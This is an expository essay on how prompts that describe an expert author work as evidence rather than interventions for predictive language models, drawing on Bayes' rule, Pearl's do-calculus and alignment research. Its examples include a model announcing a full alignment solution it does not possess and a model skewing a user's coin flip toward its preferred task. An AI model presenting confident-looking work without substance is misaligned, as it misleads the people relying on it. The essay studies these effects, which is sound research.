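# Conditioning versus intervening when eliciting capable behaviour from predictive models

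## What a predictor does with a description of its author

A language model is trained on a very large collection of documents to give a probability to each possible next word. Users get work out of it by writing the opening of a document and letting the model continue it. People who want unusually good work therefore tend to describe an unusually good author, for example by calling the writer an expert or putting the name of a respected institute at the top of the page. Such a description may bring out the expert's work, or only the kind of text that usually follows such descriptions, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

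In January 2023, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a document containing only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023). Nobody had solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. GPT-3.5 wrote that "there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem" and gave general advice about defining goals and adding ethical considerations. Hubinger and colleagues then put "ARC Technical Report" before the same heading. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in the field. This time GPT-3.5 wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and outlined what it would cover.

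The announcement is not evidence of a solution, since the printed sample contains none. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they did not know whether the article, which claimed to solve alignment, was the model's best attempt. The example is also weak evidence about prompting, because it consists of one sample per heading from a model that is long obsolete. An earlier draft used a future date in place of ARC's name, but they dropped that example after further checks persuaded them that the effect was not clearly real. Still, two words and an acronym in the heading changed the output from a refusal to a promise, and an account of prediction ought to explain why.

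### Prediction as a guess about the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, point out that this is also the average number of bits per token that a compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions. The objective doesn't include authors, but what comes next in a document depends heavily on who is writing it, so a model that can distinguish authors by their opening lines will predict better than one that cannot.

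Andreas built a toy version of this using an encyclopedia with three types of contributor in equal numbers. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed contributor. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-believer, 33% fitted a B-believer, and 36% fitted only someone who believes both. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type. The network had therefore inferred the type of author from unlabelled text, and that inference largely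 determined what it generated.

Large models can infer far more about an author than their general type. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from text she had never published, some of it from high school and some in genres she has never written in publicly. Piper had directly asked the model to guess the author, so her test is evidence of how much information a text carries about its author, but not of how much of that information the model uses when it simply continues a text.

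The author is thus a hidden variable: something that shapes the text and that the predictor never observes. If *a* ranges over possible authors, an ideal predictor computes

P(next | context) = Σₐ P(*a* | context) × P(next | context, *a*)

which is an average of what each author would write next, weighted by how probable that author is given the words so far. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the same formula with a "latent concept" where the author stands here. The weights shift as the text grows, and the model's own output counts as part of the text. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next sampled word happens to be "sentient", the predictor must from then on continue someone who believes in sentient rutabagas, although nothing committed it to that author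 one word earlier.

### Bayes' rule, and an announcement without a solution

Bayes' rule gives the weights. For two candidate authors its odds form is

P(*a*₁ | context) / P(*a*₂ | context) = [P(*a*₁) / P(*a*₂)] × [P(context | *a*₁) / P(context | *a*₂)]

The odds that one author rather than another wrote the context are the odds before reading it, multiplied by how much more likely the first author was to produce it. In a case like ARC's, suppose (with invented numbers) that of 10,000 people who write about an unsolved problem, one has a solution, 99 will announce a solution without having one (cranks, optimists, novelists), and 9,900 only discuss the problem.

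| Author | Prior, per 10,000 | Would use the title "A full solution" | Share after the title | Would add the institute's name | Share after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a solution | 1 | 50% | 0.3% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Announces one without having it | 99 | 50% | 33.2% | 10% | 82.6% |
| Discusses the problem | 9,900 | 1% | 66.4% | 1% | 16.5% |

A discussion is still the most likely continuation after the title alone. Adding the institute's name multiplies the odds of an announcement over a discussion by ten, so an announcement becomes by far the most likely. Hubinger and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature zero, where the model always emits its most probable next token, so such a shift would show up as a complete change of text.

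In the top two rows, the odds that the author has a solution rather than only announcing one start at 1 to 99 and stay there, because both kinds of author are equally likely to write these words. A longer title or a more prestigious institute raises those odds only if people with solutions use such words more often than people without. Working steps that an impostor could hardly produce would raise them a great deal.

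Hubinger and colleagues use the term *observation conditional* for a condition on what the data would show, as opposed to a condition on the fact itself. A predictor can take only the first kind. Their example is a model trained on images from a security camera in a vault. It can be conditioned on "the camera shows a diamond" but not on "there is a diamond", and the camera would also show a diamond if a thief had taken the real one and put a picture of it in front of the lens. For a language model, the camera corresponds to the whole process by which text reaches its training set. The words "an expert wrote this" are part of what that camera records, and so is a web address or date attached to a document, since somebody could have faked or mislabelled it. Typing a description does not set the author from outside, which would be a different operation, written do(author = expert) in causal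 theory.

### How closely real models follow the rule

The formula describes an ideal predictor, so applying it to real ones requires evidence. Xie and colleagues studied prompts that string together solved examples, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and end on an unfinished one. Such prompts would be improbable in the training data, because ordinary biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. They proved that the posterior still settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. The proof assumes that the training data comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step, and that the right concept is among those the training data contains. *What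 Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly stresses that this is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

Measurements on trained models give mixed evidence on whether they update beliefs by Bayes' rule. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, fed six open models symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. A linear readout of the models' internal activity recovered the correct posterior over the hidden states, accounting at its best layer for 83% to 99% of the variance, depending on the model and the source. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context, across tests ranging from puzzles in epistemology to numerical benchmarks. I see no flat contradiction, since training rewards predicting the next symbol from a stationary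 source, and revising a belief about a scientific hypothesis is a different task.

 The formula is best used for the direction in which a description pushes the prediction, and much less for its size.

### Four things a user might get

If the prompt describes a brilliant and honest researcher, the model may produce work as good as that researcher would. This requires that the model already give such an author some probability and that it be able to do the work. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Similarly, a model that predicts the right author can still fail because it lacks the necessary knowledge, and rewording the description will not fix that.

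The user may instead get text that imitates the researcher's section headings and assured tone but lacks the substance. The ARC sample looks like this. Readers can quickly spot the imitation when they can check the answer, but they may not when the problem is unsolved.

A prompt may also fit some other author better than the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues observe that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would work as a serious prompt, but equally well as the title of an April Fools' post. They suggest adding observations that would rarely accompany a joke, such as detailed technical reviews elsewhere or cryptographically signed testimonials. The better match may also be a type of document rather than a person. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats", without the formatting that marks a conversation, it closed the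 quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for programmers. That is a reasonable guess about where such a line might appear on the internet.

Finally, the context may be so unlike anything in the training data that the continuation is incoherent. Clear examples are hard to find. Hubinger and colleagues also tried some of their prompts on davinci, an older model without GPT-3.5's further training, and got a lot of repetition and memorised passages, but they attribute this to the temperature setting rather than the strangeness of the prompts.

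### Base models and post-trained models

Davinci was a base model, trained only to predict text. GPT-3.5 was a post-trained model, which OpenAI made by further training a base model to act as an assistant. Developers do this with example dialogues, human ratings, and rewards for correct answers. The account of prediction given so far fits base models better, and several measurements show by how much.

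One concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put the same question to a model many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly came out well calibrated, though nobody had trained them for it. The explanation runs through the training objective. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, then shifting some probability away from its favourite answers would lower its loss, and training should already have found so easy an improvement. Post-training with rewards pursues a different objective, and it systematically broke the calibration. (So did letting the model reason step by step before answering, even in base models.)

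Post-training also makes models worse at predicting ordinary text. Yuan and colleagues score models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. For the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS model, the score falls from 0.1763 in the base version to 0.1600 in the assistant version. "Base" is a loose label, however, because this model's standard base version was pretrained on data that included synthetic instructions. A variant pretrained without them scores almost exactly the same.

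Predictions of people matter more to a question about authors than predictions of web pages do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict each person's responses in transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effects are small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-trained models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Binz and colleagues also tried describing the author, by starting each transcript with a short interview that gave the participant's age, nationality, education and so on. The interview changed the quality of prediction by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations in both base and post-trained models,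 and it helped no more in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. Perhaps a description adds little to the participant's earlier answers, which are already in the transcript.

A post-trained model still resembles a base model in some ways. One view treats post-training itself as conditioning, with every training example serving as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Marks and colleagues find this view useful but somewhat too strong. The notebook full of cat metadata supports it, since Claude Opus 4.6 is a post-trained model and behaved there much as a base model would. A coin-flip test counts against it. They wrote a user's message that offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability exercise if a coin lands heads and asks it to help poison a city's water if the coin lands tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads"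 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%, as a model that was only predicting the coin should. The assistant's preference for the harmless task had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. The two GPT-3.5 samples also came from a post-trained model, so they may reflect OpenAI's training as well as inference about who writes technical reports.

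### The question, and what could answer it

The central question is which author a model predicts when the prompt describes a capable and honest one, and whether anything other than a description can make it predict that author. The answer matters a great deal for proposals to obtain research from predictive models. Causal theory and probability theory can establish what an ideal predictor should infer, but what a very strong predictor would infer is still disputed. Experiments need tasks with a numerical measure that distinguishes skill from its appearance, such as the return in a decision problem, the strength of a chess player, or the accuracy of answers with and without an expert's name on them. Essays on alignment are poor test material because nobody can score them reliably. Tests of honesty have to distinguish what a model's text asserts from what the model can be shown to represent.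 Studies that change the author by further training, or by editing a model's internal activity, come closest to an intervention.

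## Causal theory: observing an author and setting one

A description in a prompt gives a predictor evidence about who wrote the text, which is different from choosing who writes it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for this difference, which he illustrates with a barometer. An observed reading carries information about an incoming storm, but a reading produced by squeezing or heating the instrument does not. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013; paper dates from 1994) points out that Bayes' rule cannot distinguish the two reports, because both contain the same event, that the barometer shows *x*. He therefore writes P(*y* | *x*) for the probability of *y* after someone observes *x*, and P(*y* | do(*x*)) for its probability when someone deliberately sets the variable to *x*.

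### Graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect. For the barometer, one arrow runs from air pressure to the reading and another from air pressure to the storm. None runs from the reading to the storm. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, treats every variable as the output of a mechanism that takes in the variable's parents and a random disturbance. If the disturbances are independent of one another, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each:

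P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

An intervention do(xᵢ) replaces one mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. The factor P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) drops out of the product. In the graph, the arrows into the variable disappear and the arrows out of it stay, so an intervention can affect only what lies downstream. Squeezing the barometer cuts the arrow from air pressure to the reading, so the reading is no longer connected to the storm.

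*CausalGAN* (2017) shows the difference between conditioning and intervening in images of faces. Its image generator follows a graph in which being male is a cause of having a moustache. Conditioning on the moustache label produces only men, because nearly every face with a moustache in the dataset is male. Intervening to set the label leaves the probability of a man at 42%, as in the whole dataset, and the generator also produces women with moustaches, a combination that did not appear in its training.

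Experiments are often impossible, so a good deal of Pearl's work concerns what one can learn about do(*x*) from observation alone. The obstacle is a confounder, a variable *z* that influences both *x* and *y* and so makes *x* evidence about *y* over and above anything *x* does. Pearl calls a path from *x* to *y* that begins with an arrow pointing into *x* a back-door path. A set of variables *z* meets his back-door criterion if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that *x* affects. Then

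P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z P(*y* | *x*, *z*) × P(*z*)

whereas ordinary conditioning gives

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z P(*y* | *x*, *z*) × P(*z* | *x*)

Only the last term differs. Observing *x* changes how probable each value of *z* is, and setting *x* does not.

Pearl also gives three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. The one that matters most here says when an action and an observation are interchangeable. In the notation of Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, it reads

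P(*y* | do(*x*), do(*z*), *w*) = P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*, *w*)

provided that *y* and *z* are independent given *x* and *w* in a graph without the arrows into *x* and without the arrows out of *z*. Deleting the arrows out of *z* takes away everything *z* does, so any dependence that survives must come through a back door. If *x* and *w* close all the back doors, it makes no difference whether someone set *z* or merely saw it. A person who already knows the air pressure, for instance, need not care whether somebody has tampered with the barometer. The three rules are complete: if no sequence of them removes the do from an expression, then observational data cannot supply the answer, however much of it there is.

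### A sunny day, observed and set

Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, apply this to text. In their graph a hidden context *c* (what the writer has in mind) causes the opening of a document, the prefix, and the context and the prefix together cause the continuation. The context is then a confounder, and the two formulas become

P(continuation | prefix) = Σ_c P(*c* | prefix) × P(continuation | prefix, *c*)

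P(continuation | do(prefix)) = Σ_c P(*c*) × P(continuation | prefix, *c*)

A language model learns the distribution in the upper line, which is the same average over authors that an ideal predictor computes, with a general context in place of the author.

In the example, people talk about only two topics, the weather (75% of conversations) and fairy tales (25%), and every conversation begins with one of three equally common sentences.

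| Opening | Weather talk after observing it | Weather talk after setting it |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a sunny day" | 50% | 75% |
| "It is a lovely sunny day" | 85% | 75% |
| "It is raining" | 90% | 75% |

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. Before anyone speaks, the odds of weather over fairy tale are 3 to 1. In the example, two thirds of the fairy tales begin with "It is a sunny day", but only two ninths of the weather conversations do. The sentence is therefore three times as likely to open a fairy tale, and hearing it brings the odds to 1 to 1. If a rule forced every conversation to open with "It is a sunny day", people would still want to discuss the weather 75% of the time, and the sentence would no longer be evidence of which topic they had in mind. Its wording could still affect how they continued within each topic.

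Alabdulmohsin and Steiner suggest that prompting is an intervention of this sort, since the user forces the opening on the model. A language model would then be using the wrong weights, which might partly explain why generated text differs statistically from human text. Their measurements provide little support for this. They had models write articles from prompts with more and more information about the intended context, which should steadily reduce the problem. But on one measure (how far patterns in the text repeat across scales), articles written from an unordered list of keywords were closer to human writing than articles written from a full summary.

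Whether a prompt is an intervention depends on which system is being considered. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, consider a model with frozen weights and treat the prompt as an input and the output as its effect. A request for a politically progressive tone makes that tone far more probable than it is across prompts in general, and in that sense the user has intervened. But the user has intervened on the model's input, not on the people who wrote the training text, and the model learned how openings and continuations go together in those people's writing. It therefore responds to a sentence the user inserted with the continuation that would be likely if the sentence had occurred naturally.

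### Setting the label and setting the author

The same reasoning applies to a prompt that names an expert, with the author as the hidden context and the label as the prefix. Suppose (with invented numbers) that experts write 10% of the answers to some type of question. The label "expert" appears on 60% of the experts' answers and 10% of everyone else's. Experts are right 90% of the time and the others 30%. Suppose also that the label doesn't influence what anyone writes.

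| Operation | Chance that the author is an expert | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No label at all | 10% | 36% |
| Conditioning on the label | 40% | 54% |
| do(label = "expert") | 10% | 36% |
| do(author = expert) | 100% | 90% |

If someone stamps "expert" on every answer regardless of who wrote it, the stamp is no evidence of expertise, and the reader should still expect an average author. A label in a prompt would likewise lose its benefit if the model treated it as an intervention. Labels improve predictions because the model treats them as evidence, as though they had been applied in the usual way, according to who wrote the text.

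The assumption that labels do not influence writers is a little too strong. People asked to contribute to an expert column may take more care, which adds an arrow from the label to the text. In that case do(label) has some effect, but the result is text by an average author taking more care.

The user wants do(author = expert), but a prompt cannot perform that intervention. A prompt can set words, which are downstream of the author. By Pearl's rule, an intervention affects only what is downstream of it, so no choice of words changes who the author is. Strong evidence can still come close to the effect of setting the author directly. If 0.1% of the other authors used the label, observing it would make the author 98.5% likely to be an expert and the answer 89% likely to be correct, compared with 90% if the author were set directly.

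In Pearl's formalism, an intervention can be represented as an extra parent of the variable in the graph, with one value for "somebody set this" and another for "nobody interfered". Conditioning on that parent gives the same results as applying the do-operator. If a predictor could infer from the rest of the context that a user had typed in the label, ordinary conditioning would therefore lead it to discount the label as evidence.

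A model also cannot learn the effect of setting a label just by training on more text. Pearl shows that observation cannot determine the effect of *x* on *y* when a hidden variable influences both and *x* may also influence *y* directly, an arrangement he calls a bow pattern. Any part of the association between *x* and *y* might come from the hidden variable. Two invented worlds illustrate this problem. In both, half the documents carry the label "expert", and 80% of the labelled documents are good, compared with 20% of the unlabelled ones.

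- In one world half the writers are experts, labels are always truthful, and the whole difference in quality comes from the writers. Labelling everything "expert" would leave 50% of documents good.
- In the other, all writers are equally able, an editor assigns labels by coin toss, and people under an "expert" heading work harder. Labelling everything "expert" would make 80% of documents good.

The labels and documents have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so training on data from either world would produce the same predictor. Telling the worlds apart requires an experiment or an assumption about how labels get attached.

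### When observing an expert is as good as setting one

If the label were perfectly reliable, the predictor could condition on author = expert. By the exchange rule, this would be equivalent to do(author = expert) if no back-door path between the author and the text were open. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl considers a chain in which *z* causes *x* and *x* causes *y*, with independent disturbances, and shows that the expected value of *y* is the same whether *x* is observed or set. If *z* is schooling, *x* ability and *y* the text, then observing ability and setting it give the same expected text, as long as schooling affects the text only through ability.

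Observing an author differs from setting one when the venue influences both who writes and what they write about. Imagine two websites with the same number of answers. One is a help forum with routine questions, where experts write 20% of the answers. The other is a research forum with open problems, where experts write 80%. Experts solve 95% of the routine questions and 20% of the open problems, while other people solve 60% and 1%.

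| | Observing the author | Setting the author |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 35% correct | 57.5% correct |
| Anyone else | 48.2% correct | 30.5% correct |

Conditioning on an expert author makes expertise appear to lower the chance of a successful answer, because an expert's answer probably comes from the research forum, where most answers fail. Intervening to set the author leaves the probability of each forum at one half, and expertise then raises the chance of success.

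A prompt normally states the problem, so the problem's difficulty can no longer vary with the author, and that back door closes. Less visible ones may stay open. Experts tend to write up the problems they managed to solve, so a document in which an expert presents a solution is evidence that the problem was soluble with the means available. Giving the same problem to an expert would not make it more soluble. For an unsolved problem such as AI alignment, that difference could matter more than anything else about the author. If experts choose their own problems, the choice is an effect of the author rather than a confounder, and do(author = expert) includes the expert's preference for tractable questions. The user would then have to set both the author and the problem.

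In *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, Hu and Li (2022) measured how often a conditional model adds traits that correlate with the requested one. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the first words of a biography for a given gender. In their training data, gender and occupation went together 95% of the time, with nurses and dietitians in one group and surgeons and DJs in the other. When the model conditioned on gender alone, the occupation it generated fitted the stereotype in 84.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no connection. Hu and Li then built a model with a hidden variable for the confounder, using occupation labels on 3,000 of the 43,000 training biographies. This model draws the hidden variable from its overall distribution and only then adds the requested gender, as the back-door formula requires. Its occupations fitted the stereotype in 62.4%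 of cases, and its text matched the requested gender more often (99.2% against 95.5%).

The improvement made the biographies less fluent, with perplexity (how surprising a reference model finds the text) rising from 17 to 32. The method also depends on getting the hidden variable right. On a set of customer reviews, a version without the training steps that separate the confounder from the requested attribute did worse than plain conditioning, scoring 89.2% against 78.7% (lower is better). Hu and Li also had true gender labels for every example. No such labels exist for the ability of the people who wrote the internet, so adjusting for everything that goes along with ability would be much harder.

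### The prize and the frog

So far the words in question came from the user. After the first few sentences, however, most of the context is the model's own output, which has a different causal history from the text the model learned from. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, isolate the problem in a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize's position, θ, is box 1 or box 2 with probability 1/2 each. An expert who knows θ opens the prize box every time, and a model learns from records of the expert's games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

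As a predictor the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box *a*, only one position of the prize fits:

P(θ = *a* | *a*) = 1, and so P(prize | *a*) = 1

Now the model plays the game itself. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random from its own predictions. It then conditions on the choice as if the expert had made it, concludes that the prize must be in that box and predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain about the other box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The position of the prize caused the expert's choice, but it did not cause the model's, so the model should treat its own choice as an intervention. Setting *a* leaves θ where it was:

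P(prize | do(*a*)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, *a*) × P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The difference persists after the box is open. With a history of one action *a* and one result *o*, the two beliefs about the prize are

P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

and the factor P(*a* | θ), the evidence that the choice itself would supply, is missing from the lower one. A player can learn from the consequences of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. If a frog jumps out, the lower formula correctly puts the prize in the other box. The upper one breaks down, since it had given the frog a probability of zero.

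This matters even when the expert is fallible. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the rest 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. A model that conditions on its own pulls multiplies the odds that an arm is best, relative to any other, by 6 whenever it pulls that arm. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so the model becomes twice as confident, in terms of odds, in an arm that it pulls and loses on. In one of three sample runs, it stayed on a bad arm for the last 18 rounds and won only four of them. Another run also settled on a bad arm, and the third found the best one. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. The arithmetic is general, though six runs of twenty rounds are only an illustration.

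### A model that reads its own sentences

In text, every word the model generates is an action, and the hidden variable θ is whatever human writers know or intend that does not appear on the page. Ortega and colleagues consider three words, of which the user supplies the first and third and the model the second. An ordinary language model weights each θ by

P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

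and they argue that it should leave out the factor for x₂, because no θ lay behind that word. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that has to say who wrote a research paper. It doesn't know, and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data people who name an author have usually looked, so the name is good evidence, and the model goes on to build on its own guess as an established fact. A larger model with more data of the same kind would do likewise, since the inference is correct for the text that people write.

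Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from facts about the world to the identity of the agent. In the labelled example above, the label left the predictor with a 40% chance of an expert. Suppose the model now writes a step of reasoning that contains a mistake, of a sort that experts make 5% of the time and others 40%. Conditioning on the mistake takes the expert's chance from 40% down to 7.7%, and the rest of the answer will mostly come from someone less able. Under do the chance would stay at 40%. (How strongly real models react to their own errors is an empirical matter.)

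The case for do is weaker here than for the prize. If the task is simply to generate documents like those in the training data, the model should condition on its own words. As Alabdulmohsin and Steiner note, this follows from the chain rule of probability. A model that samples each token given all the earlier ones reproduces the distribution of whole documents, as long as its probabilities for single tokens are accurate. In the example, the model writes the mistake 26% of the time. The other 74% of the time it writes a sound step, and the probability that the author is the expert rises to 51%. The average over both cases is still 40%. A model that didn't treat its own sentences as evidence about the author would also keep this average, but it could change authors in the middle of a paragraph.

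The prize differs because the model's choice cannot change where it is. Ortega and colleagues remark that conditioning on the choice would be correct if the choice came first and determined where the prize was. A novelist's choice works this way, since writing that the prize was in the left box puts it there in the novel. The author of a generated document is like the novelist's prize, because no such person exists until the text suggests one. A menu, the real author of a research paper and the validity of a proof are like the prize in the game. A model that happens to write "we present a full solution" makes its author someone who announces a solution, and it can consistently continue as that person. But writing this doesn't determine whether a solution exists, so any later sentences that assume one rely on the delusion.

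Replacing conditioning with do in the model's own output would also fall short of setting the author. The author's probabilities would stay where the user's text had put them, so an author at 40% would remain at 40% instead of rising to 100%. The replacement is also difficult. Ortega and colleagues advise treating a word and its self-generated version as entirely different symbols, which gives three two-valued words 64 possible histories instead of eight, and training only on finished text provides no examples of the self-generated versions. They and Douglas and colleagues propose further training to supply what is missing. Conditioning on a desired outcome causes a related confusion, because the user's choice of a goal is also an action.

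Conditioning and intervening on a model's own output sometimes agree. If the model observes where the prize is before it chooses, its choice adds no information, and P(prize | θ, *a*) = P(prize | θ, do(*a*)). They also agree if the expert relied only on the record, because then there is no hidden variable for the choice to reveal. They nearly agree if outside observations identify the hidden variable almost completely. When the hidden variable is the author, it therefore helps to start with a good deal of genuine text by the author one wants. If that text has made the expert 99.9% probable, the mistake that lowered the expert's probability from 40% to 7.7% lowers it only to 99.2%.

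## Probability theory: what an improbable context implies

A prompt can only supply evidence about its author, and a more impressive description should sometimes make an ideal predictor expect a worse author. Someone trying to get a better author might add an institute's name, then an endorsement, then a glowing review. Each addition makes the context less probable, and soon no document in the training data matches it. Bayes' rule still determines what the predictor should infer.

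### The least improbable cause

An observation's improbability alone is little evidence for or against any explanation of it. Any particular sequence of 20 throws of a fair die has a probability of about one in 3.7 quadrillion, and any particular page of ordinary prose is even less probable. Bayes' rule compares explanations by the product of their prior and likelihood, so the explanation with the largest product is the most probable, even when the observation is unlikely under all of them.

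Hubinger and colleagues describe a model conditioned on the observation that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about Hubinger, it might infer a wish to live near family. If it also has the information that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation fails, and the model might instead infer an earthquake, which is rare but consistent with its information. The prompt's author may have had neither explanation in mind.

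Large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with very rare events, has an exact version of this idea for repeated draws. Suppose someone throws a fair die 10,000 times and the average comes out at 4 or more, where one would expect 3.5. Perhaps a fifth of the throws were sixes by some freak and the rest were normal, which gives an average of 4. Or perhaps all the throws leaned a little towards the high numbers. To compare such routes, let Q be the distribution of a single draw and P some other distribution over the same outcomes. Their relative entropy, in bits, is

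D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) × log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

and the probability that the frequencies in *n* draws come out close to P is roughly 2 to the power −*n*D(P‖Q). Now let E be the set of all distributions that satisfy the condition (here, an average of at least 4), and let P* be the member of E with the smallest relative entropy to Q. The conditional limit theorem, also known as the Gibbs conditioning principle, is

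P(X₁ = a | the frequencies of X₁, …, Xₙ lie in E) → P*(a) as n → ∞

If a long series of draws from a distribution Q meets a rare condition, a single draw from the series looks as if it came from the distribution that departs least from Q among those that meet the condition. The textbook chapter *Information Theory and Statistics* proves this for independent draws from a known Q with finitely many outcomes. The proof requires E, the set of distributions that meet the condition, to be closed and convex (so that it contains every mixture of its members) and to exclude Q.

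When the condition is an average, P* multiplies each probability in Q by a factor that grows exponentially with the outcome. The same chapter works out the die:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Given an average of at least 4 | 10.3% | 12.3% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 24.7% |

If 10,000 throws of a fair die average 4 or more, each number is 19% more likely than the next lower number. The relative entropy is 0.0624 bits per throw, so the probability of such an average is about 2⁻⁶²⁴. The average could also reach 4 if a fifth of the throws were freak sixes and the rest were ordinary, but the relative entropy would then be 0.119 bits per throw, making this about 2⁵⁶³ times less probable. Tel Aviv University's *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* (2015) gives a smaller example, checkable by hand.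 If −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely and the average of many draws is at least 3/7, the three values turn up in the proportions 1 : 2 : 4.

The proof counts the possible sets of frequencies. For *n* throws there are at most (*n* + 1)⁶, and this number grows far more slowly than the probabilities of the individual sets shrink. With enough throws, the sets close to P* therefore have more total probability than all the others in E.

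Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved a version of the theorem to explain why distributions of this exponential form are so common in physics. Text is not a series of independent draws. Csiszar, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, came a step closer to text by putting the condition on pairs of neighbouring draws. The limit is then a Markov chain, in which each draw depends on the one before.

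The theorem assumes that Q is known, which in the example means that the die is fair. This is the assumption that matters most for the question of authors. Anyone who saw 10,000 throws average 4 would rightly conclude that the die was loaded. Suppose that one die in a million is loaded and has exactly the probabilities in the lower row of the table. After about 280 throws with an average of 4 or more, a loaded die and a lucky run with a fair die are equally probable explanations. With fewer throws, luck is more probable, which is also the usual problem with conditioning on success in a decision problem. After 10,000 throws, the loaded die is more than 10¹⁸⁰ times as probable as luck.

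### A million documents

The theorem assumes a known die, but a predictor's author is never known with that certainty. In an invented collection of a million documents, exceptional and honest authors wrote ten, a forger who reproduces every signal of quality wrote one, and ordinary authors wrote the remaining 999,989. A signal might be an endorsement by a famous researcher or an admiring review. Each signal appears in an exceptional document with probability 0.2. In an ordinary document, the first signal appears with probability 0.001 and each later one with probability 0.004, since someone who has included one signal is more likely to include another.

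The table gives the expected number of documents of each kind that carry all the signals so far.

| Signals | Exceptional | Forged | Ordinary | Chance that the author is exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 999,989 | 0.001% |
| One | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 7.4% |
| Three | 0.08 | 1 | 0.016 | 7.3% |
| Four | 0.016 | 1 | 0.00006 | 1.6% |

The share of exceptional authors rises at first because the signals eliminate ordinary authors. The first signal multiplies the odds of an exceptional author over an ordinary one by 200, and each later signal multiplies them by 50. Each signal also divides the odds of an exceptional author over the forger by five, because exceptional authors show it only a fifth of the time and the forger always does. This has little effect on their share while most of the remaining documents are ordinary, as 74% still are after two signals.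 After three, only 1.5% are ordinary and 91% are the forger's. Each further signal therefore eliminates mostly exceptional authors and cuts their share to roughly a fifth of what it was.

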